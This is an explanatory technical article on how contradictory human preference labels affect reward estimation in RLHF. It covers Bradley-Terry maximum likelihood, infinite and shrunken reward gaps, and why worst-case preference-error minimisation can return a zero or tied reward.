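# Contradictory Human Preference Labels and Degenerate Reward Estimates

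## Pairwise judgements, fitted rewards and what counts as degenerate

Reward learning from human preferences is a way to train an AI system when nobody can write down a formula for good behaviour. People compare two things the system has done and pick the better one. A fitting procedure turns many such choices into a reward function, a rule that gives each behaviour a number. Further training then changes the system so that its behaviour scores highly. Developers apply the method to simulated robots, game-playing programs and large language models, usually under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

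When people's choices contradict one another, some fitting procedures can return a reward that is zero for every behaviour, or one that ties on exactly the comparisons where the judges disagreed. Such a reward is usually called degenerate. It can be optimal by the procedure's own criterion and still provide no useful training signal. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024) briefly remark in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning* that minimising the average or the largest error over all comparisons may often produce a degenerate reward such as zero, because human judges sometimes give conflicting feedback. Whether this happens depends on the exact fitting rule and the kind of contradiction.

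### Rewards, policies and returns

Reinforcement learning treats behaviour as a series of steps. At each step the system is in some state and takes an action, which leads to a new state. A policy is the rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run. The reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to action a in state s, and the return of a trajectory is the sum of those numbers. Many authors discount the sum by multiplying the reward at step h by γ^h, with γ between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. Training searches for an optimal policy, which is one with the highest expected return.

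With language models, the decision problem usually has a single step. The state is the user's prompt x, the action is the whole response y, and the return is one number, r(x, y).

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) fitted rewards to human choices for Atari games and simulated robots. A policy acted in its environment and learned from the current reward estimate. At the same time, contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of the policy's behaviour, and the system trained a neural network to estimate a reward that matched the choices collected so far. A contractor could pick a clip, call the two equally good, or decline to compare them, in which case the pair was excluded from the dataset. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer, and a whole task needed between half an hour and five hours of human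 time.

Language-model developers usually fit the reward before they train the policy on it. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the data used to fit it. The prompt asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. One response drafts an apology with a new deadline, and the other advises the student to say they were busy and that professors have to deal with it. The judge prefers the apology, and the record of that choice is called a preference label.

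### The Bradley-Terry model

A label shows which item a judge preferred and nothing about how much better it was. To get numbers out of labels, most procedures assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns a difference of 0 into a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 into 73%, 2 into 88% and 3 into 95%. In *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trace the formula to Ernst Zermelo, who introduced it in 1929, and to Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo system in chess, which uses the gap in points between two players to estimate how often one beats the other.

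Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y), where φ lists measurable properties of a response and θ holds the weights to be found. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) analyse this case in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* and note that φ usually comes from a pre-trained language model with its last layer removed. For comparison n, the difference vector d_n is the features of the preferred item minus those of the rejected one. The reward gap, which is the preferred item's reward minus the rejected item's, is then θ·d_n.

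The same notation covers trajectories. In that case, φ counts how often the trajectory takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted, and θ is the reward function written as a list of numbers. If items have no features and each has its own free reward, d_n has +1 in the preferred item's position, −1 in the rejected item's position and 0 elsewhere.

Maximum likelihood chooses the reward under which the observed labels are most probable. Probabilities of independent labels multiply, so their logarithms add, and the quantity to maximise is the log-likelihood:

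L(θ) = Σ log σ(θ·d_n), summed over all comparisons n.

Every term in the sum is negative. A label whose reward gap is 2 contributes −0.13, one with a gap of 0 contributes −0.69, and one with a gap of −2 contributes −2.13. The criterion therefore penalises a reward heavily for ranking a pair against the label and only slightly for ranking it correctly, with the penalty shrinking as the gap increases. A neural-network reward uses the same sum, with r(preferred) − r(rejected) in place of θ·d_n.

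This formula depends only on differences between rewards. If r fits the labels, r + 5 fits them equally well, because the 5 cancels. With language models, judges compare responses to the same prompt, so adding a different constant for each prompt also leaves the likelihood unchanged. Researchers remove this ambiguity by convention. Zhu and colleagues require the weights to sum to zero, and Christiano and colleagues rescale the fitted rewards to have mean zero and a fixed spread.

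### Three ways for labels to contradict

The simplest contradiction is a single pair labelled both ways. For example, a judge prefers A to B on Monday and B to A on Tuesday. The two labels give difference vectors d and −d, and no θ can make both θ·d and −θ·d positive.

A cycle needs at least three items, as when judges prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The difference vectors sum to zero because every term cancels in (φ(A) − φ(B)) + (φ(B) − φ(C)) + (φ(C) − φ(A)). The three reward gaps therefore also sum to zero, so at least one must be zero or negative.

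Both cases are conflicts, meaning sets of labels that no reward can satisfy strictly. For rewards of the form θ·φ, a set of labels is a conflict exactly when some non-negative weights, not all zero, make the weighted sum of the difference vectors zero (Gordan's theorem, 1873). Whether labels conflict therefore depends on the features as well as on the people. If φ contains only length, a judge who prefers the longer of two answers to a history question and the shorter of two answers to a yes-or-no question has produced a conflict, although a sensible person might make the same choices.

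The remaining kind of contradiction is between a label and a particular reward. Suppose a reward has r(A) = 1.0 and r(B) = 0.4, and a label marks B as preferred. The reward gap is −0.6, and the preference error, the amount by which the rejected item's reward exceeds the preferred item's, is 0.6. Kim and colleagues give this case as their example of conflicting feedback, but it is weaker than a conflict. If the dataset held only that label, a fitting rule could satisfy it by reversing the ranking, and the result might be wrong but would not be degenerate. The problem arises when other labels require the original ranking.

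Cycles among labels can arise by chance. If three responses are equally good and a judge tosses a coin for each of the three pairs, the labels form a cycle one time in four. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) sets a stronger condition for a cyclic preference. Each item in the cycle must be more likely than not to beat the next, a pattern that no single reward can produce under the Bradley-Terry model. According to the review *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), this happens when different attributes decide different comparisons. A judge might prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its brevity, and C to A for its tone.

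The Bradley-Terry model can also fail to fit preferences that don't form a cycle. Xing (2026) proves in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that a Bradley-Terry reward reproduces a set of choice probabilities if and only if the log odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the two choices' probabilities) sum to zero around every cycle of compared items. The reward is then unique up to an added constant. Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 60% of the time. The odds are 1.5 to 1 in each case, so the model requires odds of 2.25 to 1 for A over C, or 69%. If people prefer A to C only 60% of the time, no reward reproduces all three probabilities, even though every majority agrees with the order A, B, C.

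### Ten comparisons of one pair

A single pair of responses is enough to show most of the arithmetic of contradictory labels. If people compare two responses to the same prompt, A and B, ten times, the labels might split 10 to 0, 9 to 1, 6 to 4 or 5 to 5. If d is the difference vector for a label that prefers A, a 9 to 1 split in favour of A gives nine copies of d and one copy of −d.

The flip rate ε is the share of labels that reverse the judgement they should record. The table compares two simple explanations of each split. In the first, A is better and each label has a 10% chance of being reversed (ε = 0.1). In the second, the judges have no preference and every label is a coin toss.

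| Split (A to B) | Can a reward satisfy every label strictly? | Chance if A is better and ε = 0.1 | Chance if every label is a coin toss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 to 0 | Yes | 35% | 0.1% |
| 9 to 1 | No | 39% | 1% |
| 6 to 4 | No | 1% | 21% |
| 5 to 5 | No | 0.1% | 25% |

One contrary label in ten is thus to be expected from a clear preference and an occasional slip. Christiano and colleagues built slips into their model by assuming that a judge answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%. They did so because under the plain Bradley-Terry model the error rate approaches zero as the gap in reward between two clips grows, whereas people keep making some mistakes even on easy comparisons.

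Disagreement between judges is distinct from labelling mistakes, though both can produce identical labels. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference labels as judgements that people make under instructions, time pressure and possible ambiguity, on which two reasonable annotators may differ. A 6 to 4 split may come from six people who firmly prefer A and four who firmly prefer B, none of them mistaken. Fang and colleagues describe a mixture model in which each group has its own rewards and the overall preference probability is the average across groups, weighted by size. If 60% of judges have a reward gap of 3 in favour of A and 40% have a gap of 3 in favour of B, A wins about 59% of comparisons. A single population with a gap of 0.37 in favour of A gives the same figure. More labels on that pair would make the 59% estimate more precise but would not help distinguish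 the two explanations.

A near-even split may mean that two responses are close in value. Xing adds that one may instead be much better in a way that a hurried judge fails to notice, such as when the other contains a subtle factual error. The Bradley-Terry model fits a small reward gap in both cases.

### What a policy does with a degenerate reward

A degenerate reward fits the criterion, in the sense that no other reward does better by it, and yet cannot guide behaviour. It helps to separate two ways of training the policy. The simple one looks for the highest expected reward and nothing else. Language-model developers normally subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π0, typically the model as it was before this stage. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, times a strength β. Zeng and colleagues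 give the optimal policy in closed form: it is proportional to π0(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). For two responses this means

π(A)/π(B) = π0(A)/π0(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β).

Under a reward of zero, every trajectory has return zero, so every policy is optimal. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) calls a reward trivial on a set of policies if all of them have the same expected return. Kim and colleagues object that such a reward fails to separate an expert's policy from any other. With the KL penalty, the exponential equals 1 everywhere and the only optimal policy is π0, so the best that training can do is leave the model unchanged.

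A constant reward has the same effect on language models and on any task in which all runs have the same length, but it can be harmful where a run can end early. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe a grid world with a reward of −1 per step, where the best policy is to reach the goal as quickly as possible. Adding 2 to every reward makes each step earn +1, so the best policy becomes avoiding the goal forever. Comparisons between segments of equal length cannot distinguish the two rewards, because the added constant cancels.

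A reward that ties on disputed pairs does less damage. If r(A) = r(B) and a third response C scores far lower, the policy still learns to avoid C. It has no reason to choose between A and B, and with the penalty it keeps the ratio they had under π0. The labels support a tie when they split 5 to 5, but a tie on a 9 to 1 split discards a strong majority because of one contrary label. Ties can also spread to other pairs, because two responses that tie with a third must tie with each other. If disputed pairs link all the items in a dataset, the reward is constant.

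Infinite gaps arise where the labels agree. With a split of 10 to 0, a larger reward gap always makes the ten labels more probable, so the likelihood has no maximum and the fitted gap grows for as long as the fitting runs. Fang and colleagues state the general case, that the estimated reward of an item that wins every comparison diverges to infinity. The ranking matches the labels, but the size of the gap, which the policy formula uses, is meaningless. As the gap grows, exp((r(A) − r(B))/β) grows without limit for any fixed β, and the policy moves all its probability from B to A however strong the penalty is. *Preference Alignment with Flow Matching* (2024) describes this collapse of the penalty for a response that always wins. Citing *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, by Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, it notes that finite data can cause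 the collapse even when the underlying preference is not absolute. For example, a response that people prefer four times in five wins all ten comparisons about 11% of the time.

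## What maximum likelihood does with contradictory labels

A contrary label makes the fitted reward gap smaller but never rules a reward out, because the Bradley-Terry model gives every label some probability. In the ten comparisons of A and B, the gap is infinite when all the labels agree, shrinks with each contrary label, and reaches zero when the labels split 5 to 5. The estimate is therefore finite only if some labels contradict each other.

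The derivation takes a few lines. The gradient of the log-likelihood, which points in the direction of steepest increase, is

∇L(θ) = Σ (1 − σ(θ·d_n)) d_n, summed over all comparisons n.

Each label contributes its difference vector to the gradient of the log-likelihood, weighted by the probability that the current reward gives to the opposite choice. A label has a weight of 0.05 if the reward gives it a probability of 95%, and a weight of 0.95 if the reward gives it a probability of 5%. The log-likelihood is concave, so θ is optimal exactly when the gradient is zero.

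Suppose k of N labels rank A above B, and write g for the gap r(A) − r(B). The gradient of the log-likelihood is zero when k(1 − σ(g)) = (N − k)σ(g), which simplifies to σ(g) = k/N. The fitted probability therefore equals the observed share of labels for A, and the gap is g = log(k/(N − k)). The gap is 0 for a 5 to 5 split, 0.405 for 6 to 4, 2.197 for 9 to 1, and infinite for 10 to 0.

### When the whole reward is zero

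At θ = 0 every σ equals one half, so the gradient is half the sum of the difference vectors d_n. A reward of zero is therefore optimal exactly when the d_n sum to zero. This condition is much stronger than the one for a conflict, because every label must have the same weight in the sum.

For a reward built from features, the condition means that preferred and rejected items have the same average features. If length is the only feature and preferred and rejected responses have the same average length, the fitted weight on length is zero. If each item has its own free reward, the condition means that every item wins as many comparisons as it loses. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, credit Fienberg with the general rule that, at the maximum, each item's observed number of wins equals the number expected under the fitted probabilities.

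A cycle with one label per pair meets the condition, and so does a cycle in which judges mostly agree on each pair. If each pair has ten labels and judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A nine times each, every item has ten wins and ten losses. The fitted reward is constant and predicts 50% for every pair, although the judges had a clear preference on each one.

Even a small imbalance breaks the cancellation. If the labels are A over B twice, B over C once and C over A once, the fitted reward for A is 0.84 higher than for B, with C halfway between them. This fit agrees with the repeated label and contradicts the other two. In a large dataset, exact cancellation is unlikely even if the labels are pure noise. When N judges label one pair by coin toss, the fitted gap varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 2/√N, or 0.2 for 100 labels. Labels that nearly cancel therefore usually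 produce a small reward under maximum likelihood, rather than a reward of exactly zero.

### When no finite estimate exists

Infinite estimates arise more easily. Albert and Anderson classified the possible cases for logistic regression in 1984, and the Bradley-Terry model is a logistic regression on difference vectors d_n. The labels are completely separated if some θ makes every reward gap θ·d_n positive. They are quasi-completely separated if no θ does that but some θ makes at least one gap positive and none negative. Otherwise they overlap, which is the only case with a finite maximum. Under either kind of separation, adding larger multiples of the separating θ to any candidate reward raises at least one gap and lowers none, so the likelihood keeps increasing.

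Labels are completely separated exactly when they contain no conflict. However, a conflict does not guarantee a finite estimate. Suppose judges split 5 to 5 between A and B, and always prefer both of them to C. These labels contain a conflict but are still quasi-completely separated. Maximum likelihood returns a tie between A and B and an infinite gap between each of them and C, so one reward has both kinds of degeneracy.

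For items with free rewards, Ford found an equivalent condition in 1957. All the estimates are finite if and only if, however the items are divided into two groups, each group won at least one comparison against the other. Butler and Whelan turn this condition into a procedure by drawing an arrow from the winner of each comparison to the loser and finding which items can be reached from which. If the arrows lead from A to B and back, the gap between them is finite. If they lead only from A to B, the fitted probability that A wins is 1. If they lead neither way, the labels don't determine the probability. For rewards built from features, Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, check for separation with a linear program that searches for a θ that maximizes the sum of the gaps while keeping every gap nonnegative.

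Choosing the pairs carefully does not guarantee that the maximum likelihood estimate exists. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that the estimate may not exist even when comparisons link all the items, and that Ford's condition can be checked only once the outcomes are known. Before then, a designer can only make existence likely, by collecting many comparisons among items whose true rewards are not too far apart.

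Software may not report the failure. Kosmidis and Firth (2020), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, fitted a Bradley-Terry model to 262 basketball games from the 2014–15 NBA season. The Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of their games so far. A standard routine in the statistical language R estimated their strength relative to the San Antonio Spurs as −19.24, with a standard error of 844.97, and gave no warning. The true maximum likelihood estimate is minus infinity. Anyone who took the standard error at face value would find no evidence that the two teams differed, although the Spurs had won 13 of their 17 games.

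The −19.24 is where the routine stopped. Gradient-based training, the method for neural-network rewards, behaves similarly. On a pair with a 10 to 0 split, the gradient shrinks roughly as e^(−g), so the gap g grows like the logarithm of the number of steps, and each additional unit takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the one before. The size of the gap then measures how long training ran. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that the direction of θ does converge, very slowly, to the maximum-margin solution. For preference labels, this is the θ that makes the smallest reward gap as large as possible among all θ of a given length.

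An infinite gap can also favour the worse option. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, consider three options with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Judges compare the first two options 1,000 times, but the first and third only once. That single label favours the third option with probability 0.27, and when it does, the fit places the third option infinitely far above the first. A policy that maximises the fitted reward then picks the third option, whose true reward is 0. The other 1,000 labels don't correct the error, because none of them involves the third option. They also show that for any number of comparisons above 500 there is a three-option problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the expected prediction loss exceeds the best possible one by an arbitrarily large amount.

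A standard way to keep the estimate finite is to add a penalty based on Jeffreys' prior. Kosmidis and Firth prove that in logistic regression, if the features are not redundant, the penalised estimate is always finite and the penalty moves the fitted probabilities towards one half. For a single pair, the penalty is equivalent to adding half a label to each side. The gaps for the four splits become 3.04, 1.85, 0.37 and 0. In the example with one stray label, the third option would be log 3 = 1.10 above the first, which is finite but still wrong.

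### Random flips shrink the gaps unevenly

Flipped labels supply contradictions at a steady rate, and with many labels per pair their effect has an exact formula. Let Δ be the true gap between two items, so that a judge prefers the better one with probability σ(Δ), and let each label then be reversed with probability ε. The dataset records the better item as preferred if the judge chose it and no flip occurred, or if the judge chose the other and a flip did:

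p = (1 − ε)σ(Δ) + ε(1 − σ(Δ)) = (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ) + ε.

Maximum likelihood matches the fitted probability to p, so the fitted gap is log(p/(1 − p)). Even if Δ is infinite, p cannot exceed 1 − ε, so the fitted gap cannot exceed log((1 − ε)/ε).

| True gap | Fitted gap, ε = 0.1 | Fitted gap, ε = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 0.81 |
| infinite | 2.20 | 0.85 |

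Random flips at rate ε multiply small reward gaps by about 1 − 2ε and shrink large ones proportionally much more. At ε = 0.1, a gap of 0.5 keeps four fifths of its size, while a gap of 4 keeps half. The order within each pair stays the same as long as ε is below 0.5. The gaps all fall to zero only at ε = 0.5, where the labels contain no information. Above 0.5, every order reverses.

Uniform shrinkage would do little harm, because a policy that only maximises reward doesn't change when every reward is halved, and with a KL penalty the developer could halve β to compensate. Some kinds of noise do shrink gaps uniformly. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates vaguer judges by dividing every gap by a temperature T before applying the logistic function. As that paper notes, doubling T halves every gap, so a pair that judges labelled correctly 90%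 of the time drops to 75%. A Bradley-Terry reward still fits such labels exactly. Flips don't shrink gaps uniformly, because they affect easy comparisons as often as hard ones, and on an easy comparison even a small share of wrong labels is strong evidence against a large gap.

*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) draws a similar distinction between independent flips and errors concentrated near ties, for a training method that uses each label directly as +1 or −1, with no Bradley-Terry fit. Independent flips at rate ε multiply the expected label by 1 − 2ε, whatever the gap between the two responses, and do not reduce the label's variance. Keeping the same precision relative to the signal therefore takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, or about 1.6 times as many at ε = 0.1 and 6 times at ε = 0.3. If errors are concentrated near ties, comparisons with a large gap keep almost their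 full weight.

If ε is known, a developer can put the formula for p into the likelihood and recover Δ. Christiano and colleagues in effect did this by assuming that 10% of answers are random, which corresponds to ε = 0.05.

### The fit then depends on which pairs judges compare

With more than two items, uneven shrinkage also makes the Bradley-Terry model misspecified, even if it was exactly right before the flips. For example, if A, B and C have true rewards of 4, 2 and 0, the true gaps are 2 for A–B, 2 for B–C and 4 for A–C. With ε = 0.1, fitting each pair alone would give gaps of about 1.42, 1.42 and 2.05. But the A–C gap must equal the sum of the other two, which is 2.83 before rounding, so no single set of scores reproduces all three fitted gaps.

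*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that, with unlimited labels, maximum likelihood minimises the average KL divergence between the true and fitted choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often judges compare it. The weights make no difference if some reward can match every true probability, because all the divergences are then zero. Otherwise, the weights determine which pairs fit well. The table shows the result for several choices of pairs, with unlimited labels on each.

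| Pairs compared | Gap A to B | Gap B to C | Gap A to C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True gaps | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| A–B and B–C | 1.42 | 1.42 | 2.83 |
| A–B and A–C | 1.42 | 0.63 | 2.05 |
| B–C and A–C | 0.63 | 1.42 | 2.05 |
| All three, equally often | 1.21 | 1.21 | 2.43 |

The order of the rewards is correct in every row, but a policy may also need the sizes of the differences between them. For example, a policy might have to choose between getting B for certain and a gamble that leads to A 60% of the time and to C otherwise. Under the true rewards, the gamble is better, with an expected reward of 2.4 compared with 2 for B. If judges compared only B with C and A with C, the fitted values are 1.23 for the gamble and 1.42 for B, so the policy chooses B.

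With a fourth item, the fit can even get the order wrong. Suppose D has a true reward of 4.5, the highest of the four, and judges compare it only with C. The fit shrinks the gap of 4.5 between D and C to 2.10. If judges also compare A with B and B with C, the fit puts A 2.83 above C and therefore ranks A above D. This happens because flips shrink a large gap more when it is measured in one step than when it is measured as a chain of small steps. More labels on the same pairs would reinforce the error, whereas direct comparisons of A and D would provide evidence against it.

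Pukdee and colleagues tested their account on synthetic data. They started with choice probabilities that fit the Bradley-Terry model, then perturbed them so that no reward could reproduce them but the best-fitting reward stayed the same. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the learned reward approached the same target in both cases. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points on the original data, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 on the perturbed data. Much of the remaining error on the perturbed data comes from the model, so more labels can't remove it. Pooling labels from judges with different preferences can make the Bradley-Terry model misspecified in the same way.

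### A wrong choice from perfect labels

Kim and colleagues also use an example with uneven sampling to argue against maximum likelihood. Their Proposition F.1 concerns a bandit, a single-step decision problem, in which the true order of three actions is a3, then a2, then a1. They assume an evaluator who always prefers the better action and who compares a1 with a2 many times, a2 with a3 rarely, and a1 with a3 never. The fitted rewards must sum to zero, and their squares must sum to at most 1.

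The labels contain no contradiction, so without the bound the likelihood would keep increasing as the gaps in the correct order grew without limit. With the bound, a larger gap on one pair limits the gap on the other. If the two pairs have equally many labels, the best rewards for a1, a2 and a3 are −0.71, 0 and 0.71. If the first pair has 40 times as many labels, the best rewards are about −0.74, 0.67 and 0.06. Separating a1 from a2 now contributes most of the likelihood, so the fit raises a2 above a3, and a policy that maximises this reward wrongly chooses a2 instead of a3.

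The proof shows that the reversal happens whenever the first pair has more than 2e³ (about 40) times as many labels as the second, but a much smaller ratio is enough. Setting the rewards of a2 and a3 equal in the optimality conditions gives the exact threshold, 1 + e^√1.5, or about 4.4.

Kim and colleagues extend the result to the pessimistic estimator from *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, which subtracts a penalty from actions with little data. Since a3 appears in fewer comparisons than a2, its penalty is at least as large, and the policy still chooses a2.

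Their own method keeps every reward function with values between −1 and 1 whose preference error on each label is at most a tolerance ε_r. A single label that prefers a3 to a2 then counts as much as a thousand labels on the other pair. The proof allows ε_r to be zero or negative, but at zero the method can keep a reward function that ties a2 and a3, such as one that is zero everywhere, because a tie has a preference error of zero. The method is sure to select a3 only if ε_r is strictly negative, which requires a positive margin on every label. This relies on the perfect evaluator, because if one label preferred a2 to a3 and another preferred a3 to a2, no reward function could satisfy both margins.

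The example is therefore an objection to fitting a bounded Bradley-Terry reward to an evaluator who never errs, not evidence that contradictory labels defeat maximum likelihood. Without the bound, flipped labels would help. With ε = 0.1 and many labels, both compared pairs would have a fitted gap of 2.197, and the order would be right at any sampling ratio. In practice, remedies for infinite gaps need caution. Fang and colleagues mention ridge regularisation, a penalty on the squared rewards, as a way to guarantee a unique finite estimate, but it can cause the same reversal as the hard bound, at a sampling ratio that rises as the penalty weakens.

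### When a large model memorises the noise

The shrinkage formula assumes many labels for every pair, or at least many more labels than parameters. Language-model data often don't meet this assumption. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) notes that each pair of responses typically has one annotation, or at most a few, while the trained models can have billions of parameters. A pair with one label is always a unanimous 1 to 0 split. Only features shared with other pairs can stop its gap from growing, but a model with enough features can satisfy all the labels at once.

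Candès and Sur cite a 1960s result by Thomas Cover on how many features are enough to separate labels that are pure coin tosses. Let p be the number of features and n the number of labels, both large. The labels are almost certainly separable if p/n is above one half, and if it is below one half, they almost certainly overlap and the estimate is finite. By Cover's counting formula, the chance that the labels are separable equals the chance of at most p − 1 heads in n − 1 fair tosses. With 1,000 labels, that is about 0.1% for 450 features, 50% for 500 and 99.9% for 550.

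The same meaningless labels can thus produce very different rewards, depending on the number of features. With a few features, the contradictions mostly cancel and the reward is close to zero. With 550 features, some θ fits every coin-toss label, and maximum likelihood sends the reward gaps to infinity. That reward would rank new pairs no better than chance, while assigning each ranking a probability approaching 1.

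Candès and Sur derive the threshold for labels that depend on the features. Assuming normally distributed features and a logistic model, they prove that the threshold on p/n is one half when there is no signal, falls as the signal grows, and approaches zero as the signal becomes infinitely strong. In simulations with 4,000 observations, the switch from finite to infinite estimates closely followed the predicted curve. Flipping labels weakens the signal, so it should raise the threshold, though never above one half. Contradictory labels can therefore keep the estimate finite only while the model has too few features to fit them.

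Even a simple reward model can be near this boundary. Pukdee and colleagues trained a linear reward on 10,000 real preference pairs, using 4,096 frozen features per response from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so p/n is about 0.41. Coin-toss labels would probably still overlap at that ratio if the features were normally distributed, but labels with a fairly strong signal might be separable.

A neural network that learns its own features has no such clean threshold, but it can fit far more label patterns than a linear model on fixed features. When it fits a flipped label, it ranks that pair backwards, and the reward gap grows as training continues. Developers can limit this by stopping training early. Zhu and colleagues designed their data-smoothing method partly in response to reports that a reward model's loss on held-out comparisons gets worse after one pass through the data. They attribute this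 to rarely compared items acquiring extreme rewards from very few labels. Measuring how much language reward models shrink reward gaps, and how much they memorise labels, requires experiments with deliberately flipped labels.

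## Why minimising preference error can return a zero reward

Maximum likelihood assumes a model of how judges choose, but Kim and colleagues don't. They score a reward by its preference error on each label, −θ·d_n, and restrict every individual reward to the range from −1 to 1. The error is negative when the reward agrees with the label, so agreement improves the score and contradiction worsens it.

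The warning that minimising the average or the largest error may often return a zero reward comes without a proof and is only half right. A zero reward minimises the largest error whenever the labels conflict, but it minimises the average only if the difference vectors cancel exactly, which is rare. The warning fits the average much better if negative errors count as zero, because a zero reward is then optimal for any labels, even consistent ones.

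### The largest error

The worst-case rule picks the reward whose largest error is as small as possible:

minimise, over θ, the maximum over n of (−θ·d_n).

A zero reward makes every gap 0, so the largest error is 0. Another reward does better only if its gap is positive on every label. By Gordan's theorem of the alternative, such a reward exists unless some non-negative weights μ_n, not all zero, make Σ μ_n d_n equal to zero.

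The reward and the weights cannot both exist, because the dot product of θ with the weighted sum would then be both zero and positive. One of them must exist, because the weighted averages of the d_n form a region that either contains the origin or doesn't. If it does, the weights exist. If it doesn't, we can choose θ to be the point of the region closest to the origin. Every d_n then lies at least as far as that point in the direction of θ, so every θ·d_n is positive.

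If some θ satisfies every label, scaling it down to fit the box keeps all the gaps positive. Its largest error is then negative, while a zero reward has an error of 0, so a zero reward is not optimal. The worst-case rule returns the reward whose smallest gap is largest.

If the labels conflict, we can scale the weights μ_n to sum to 1. For any θ, the weighted average of the gaps is then zero, so at least one gap is zero or negative and the largest error is at least 0. A zero reward has a largest error of 0, so it is optimal. Any other optimal reward must also have a largest error of 0, so none of its gaps is negative. Since their weighted average is zero, every gap with a positive weight must be zero, which means that every optimal reward ties on each comparison with a positive weight.

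If nine labels are for A and one is for B, equal weights on the B label and one of the A labels cancel, so A and B tie. The same happens when 999 labels are for A and one is for B.

The tie need not extend to the rest of the data. Suppose judges split 9 to 1 between A and B and always prefer both to C. Any reward with r(A) = r(B) and r(C) no higher is optimal. A policy trained with rewards of 1, 1 and −1 for A, B and C would learn to avoid C, while one trained with rewards of 0, 0 and 0 would learn nothing. Both sets of rewards have a largest error of 0, so which one is returned depends on the solver.

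When each item has its own free reward and each comparison is an arrow from winner to loser, a comparison carries weight exactly when its arrow lies on a closed loop. All the optimal rewards are constant if and only if every item can be reached from every other by following the arrows, which is also Ford's condition for finite maximum likelihood estimates. So the contradictions that make maximum likelihood estimates finite also leave the worst-case rule with only constant rewards.

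Conflicts are hard to avoid when judges label the same pairs repeatedly. With a flip rate of 0.1 and no other source of disagreement, two labels on one pair agree 82% of the time. If judges label twenty pairs twice each, the chance that no pair has contradictory labels is 2%. But when a large model has enough features and is trained on one label per pair, even coin-toss labels almost certainly contain no conflict, and the worst-case rule returns a non-zero reward that fits the noise.

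### Conflicts that come from the features

Under a linear reward, comparisons can conflict even when no one disagrees. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, apply Gordan's theorem to the majority's choice on each pair and interpret the theorem's weights on these comparisons as a flow. Each weight μ is the amount flowing from the preferred item to the rejected one, and an item's net flow is its outflow minus its inflow. A reward that strictly satisfies every comparison exists unless, for some non-zero flow, the items' features, each multiplied by that item's net flow, sum to zero.

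A cycle always allows such a flow. Without a cycle, some net flows are non-zero, but the features can still cancel. Nasipuri and colleagues consider three items described by a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can only rise or fall with that feature, so it can produce only two of the six possible orders.

Suppose items A, B and C have features 0, 1 and 2, and every judge prefers B to the other two. A flow of 1 from B to A and 1 from B to C gives B a net flow of 2 and the others −1 each. Weighted by net flow, the features sum to 2 × 1 − 1 × 0 − 1 × 2 = 0, so the worst-case rule returns θ = 0, even though the judges are unanimous and their preferences form a sensible order.

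A second feature can remove this conflict if the three items no longer lie on a line. Nasipuri and colleagues prove more generally that d features suffice for up to d + 1 items in general position, meaning that three items do not lie on a line and four do not lie on a plane. The result applies only to comparisons without cycles, because no features can resolve a cycle.

### The average error

Under Kim and colleagues' definition of error, the average error is −θ·d̄, where d̄ is the average difference vector. This is linear in θ, so its minimum over the box lies at a corner. Each entry of θ is 1 where d̄ is positive and −1 where d̄ is negative, and any value is optimal where d̄ is zero. In their setting, an action in a given state receives a reward of 1 if the preferred trajectories take it more often than the rejected ones, after discounting, and −1 if they take it less often.

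A zero reward is therefore optimal only if the difference vectors sum to zero, which is also the condition for maximum likelihood. Flipping each label at random with probability ε only multiplies the expected value of d̄ by 1 − 2ε, so with enough labels the signs, and hence the corner, stay the same for any ε below 0.5. Under the worst-case rule, however, a single flipped label forces a tie if the same pair also has a correct label.

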